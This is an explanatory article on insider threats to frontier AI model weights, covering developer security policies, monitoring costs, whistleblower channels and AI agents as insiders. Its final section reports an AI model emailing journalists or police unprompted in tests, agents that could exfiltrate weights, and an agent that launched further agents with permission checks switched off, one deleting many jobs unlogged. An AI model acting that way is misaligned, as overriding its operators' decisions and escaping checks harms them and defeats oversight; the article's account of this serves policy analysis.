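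The timing also drew criticism, since Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. The standard mattered because Anthropic had promised at the time to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could reply that it announced the change openly and that claiming to stop such insiders would have been false. Both points are fair, but a company that can't meet a standard can also say so without changing it.

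Another dispute is about staff at the companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that the promise has to cover espionage teams at those three companies, whose senior staff could access the machines. The promise holds if such people count as sophisticated insiders because their employers host the weights, but it then excludes hundreds of people with competing interests whom few readers would think of as Anthropic's insiders. Encrypted processing would help here more than any controls Anthropic could place on its own staff.

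In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate its own plans from its far stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that the controls bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that security now has to cover insiders. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had reached the threshold at which they apply.

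Anthropic's own plan for insiders is mainly to watch them more closely. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". A broader programme to strengthen its internal systems runs until July 2027. Both are non-binding public targets that Anthropic can revise.

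### Other developers

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to stored weights in its research systems needed approval from several people, and that its research network blocked all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also put fingerprint checks on some rooms, kept some technology offline, and grouped staff into "tents" whose members could discuss a project only with each other. RAND recommends much the same defences, but OpenAI did not say which insiders these measures would stop.

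Google DeepMind tied its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommended roughly level 2 security for a model that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, level 3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. RAND leaves insiders out of level 2, so the security recommended for a model that could help make a biological weapon might not protect it from staff. But level 2 was a minimum, and Google's actual security may well be better.

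Meta's 2025 framework restricts access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, and xAI said the same year that its security could stop a motivated attacker who lacked state backing. Neither company said whether these protections covered its own engineers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is more specific. It calls for background checks on anyone who could access unreleased weights, and for interfaces that make copying harder. But each company still decides which attackers it aims to stop, so the code does not clearly rule out an exclusion like Anthropic's.

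Outsiders can hardly check these defenses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which would mean they could probably stop an insider. Anthropic's statement that nobody can stop sophisticated insiders is more credible, because admitting this goes against the company's own interest.

### What strict security costs

All of these defences slow research down. Engineers lose time waiting for approval, and a researcher who cannot look directly at the weights may miss something. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most damage productivity and company culture. Anthropic has tried to measure the lost productivity by building small isolated environments and running ordinary work in them. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models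 in isolated environments soon, but it gave no figure for the lost productivity.

Protecting methods burdens staff more than protecting weights does. A company can lock up a file and still let people talk freely, but to protect an idea it has to limit what they discuss. Researchers who cannot discuss their work repeat each other's mistakes, and those who value openness may leave for a company with fewer rules. If they do, the company may lose some of the people most likely to object when it does something wrong.

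Staff may also resent being watched. In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined the results of earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work. Monitored employees performed no better, and they were less satisfied, more stressed and more likely to break rules or harm their employer. These correlations were small, around 0.1, and few of the studies involved valuable secrets, but monitoring that catches some leakers could still push a few others towards leaking. A company can reduce this risk by recording access to the weights thoroughly and leaving people's private messages and opinions alone.

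Strict secrecy also makes a company's safety claims harder to check. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all its regular staff, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. It cited the company's growth and some very sensitive details. RAND recommends this kind of compartmentalisation, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake. The public sees even less. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts the company's caveats on six of the ten weight-security controls and does not identify the six.

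Yet outside scrutiny can improve security. Early in 2026, a staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Such a reviewer is also an insider under the broad definition and might leak. But almost no reviewer needs a copy of the weights, so a company can usually admit reviewers without adding much risk.

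Contractors are harder to guard against because they are numerous and other companies hire them. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's models through outside companies that collect human feedback, and only those companies had vetted them. Anthropic learned only from an outsider's warning, in April 2026, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. This was probably the episode that Bloomberg had reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic closed the route within a day and that nobody took any weights.

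### Could a hotline prevent a leak?

An employee who thinks their company is endangering the public may leak because nobody inside will listen. A trusted way to complain might prevent some of these leaks, and it would cost much less than isolated buildings. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. It gives the board quarterly updates and promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. It also says it won't use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an update that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

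OpenAI's attempt to stop departing employees from criticising it went badly. In May 2024 Vox reported that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Where no adequate channel existed, they wanted staff to be free to make information about risks public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

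Lawmakers have adopted part of this programme. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response. But the law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Engineers on other teams and contractors have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, even though much of what worries AI staff is legal.

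A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by covering contractors and protecting people who report weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but neither chamber had voted on it by early 2026.

The European Union offers whistleblowers the broadest protection. Its general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But the disclosure must be necessary to reveal the breach, which might be true of publishing an internal memo but almost certainly not of publishing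 the weights.

The evidence that channels like these prevent leaks is indirect, because it concerns lawsuits rather than leaks. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of internal reports at more than 900 American companies. Companies whose employees used the internal hotline more later faced about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. Hotline reports may help companies fix problems early, or well-run companies may simply have both better hotlines and fewer lawsuits.

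A bad channel for complaints can do harm, as the case of Thomas Drake shows. Drake, an NSA official, complained about a surveillance programme to his superiors, to congressional staff and to the Defense Department's inspector general before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, and the case collapsed a year later. Snowden has said that there could have been no Edward Snowden without a Thomas Drake. He was defending himself, but anyone in his position could see that Drake had tried the official route first and was still prosecuted.

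OpenAI has already had a dispute like this about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, sent board members a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies. He says managers reprimanded him for it, and that the memo was a major reason they fired him in April 2024. OpenAI denies this and says he had shared internal information with outsiders. Whoever is right, other employees heard that a man who warned the board about security had lost his job.

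Reporting channels would probably do the most for people who want to expose danger or wrongdoing. They do little for someone who thinks AI should be free for everyone, because that person objects to the secrecy itself, which no investigation will end. Even so, a company loses little by listening to such people.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work inside AI companies, often with an engineer's access, and an agent might disclose information on its own judgement. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police in tests where it had evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. An agent that misread the evidence could expose an innocent company, and one with access to weights could in principle release them. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, so developers have to rely on limiting its access and checking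 what it does. The European code of practice already treats models that copy themselves out of a company as an insider threat. Monitoring still has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive group of computers, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't be sure, because it had no record of what the agents did and found out only because the jobs were gone.
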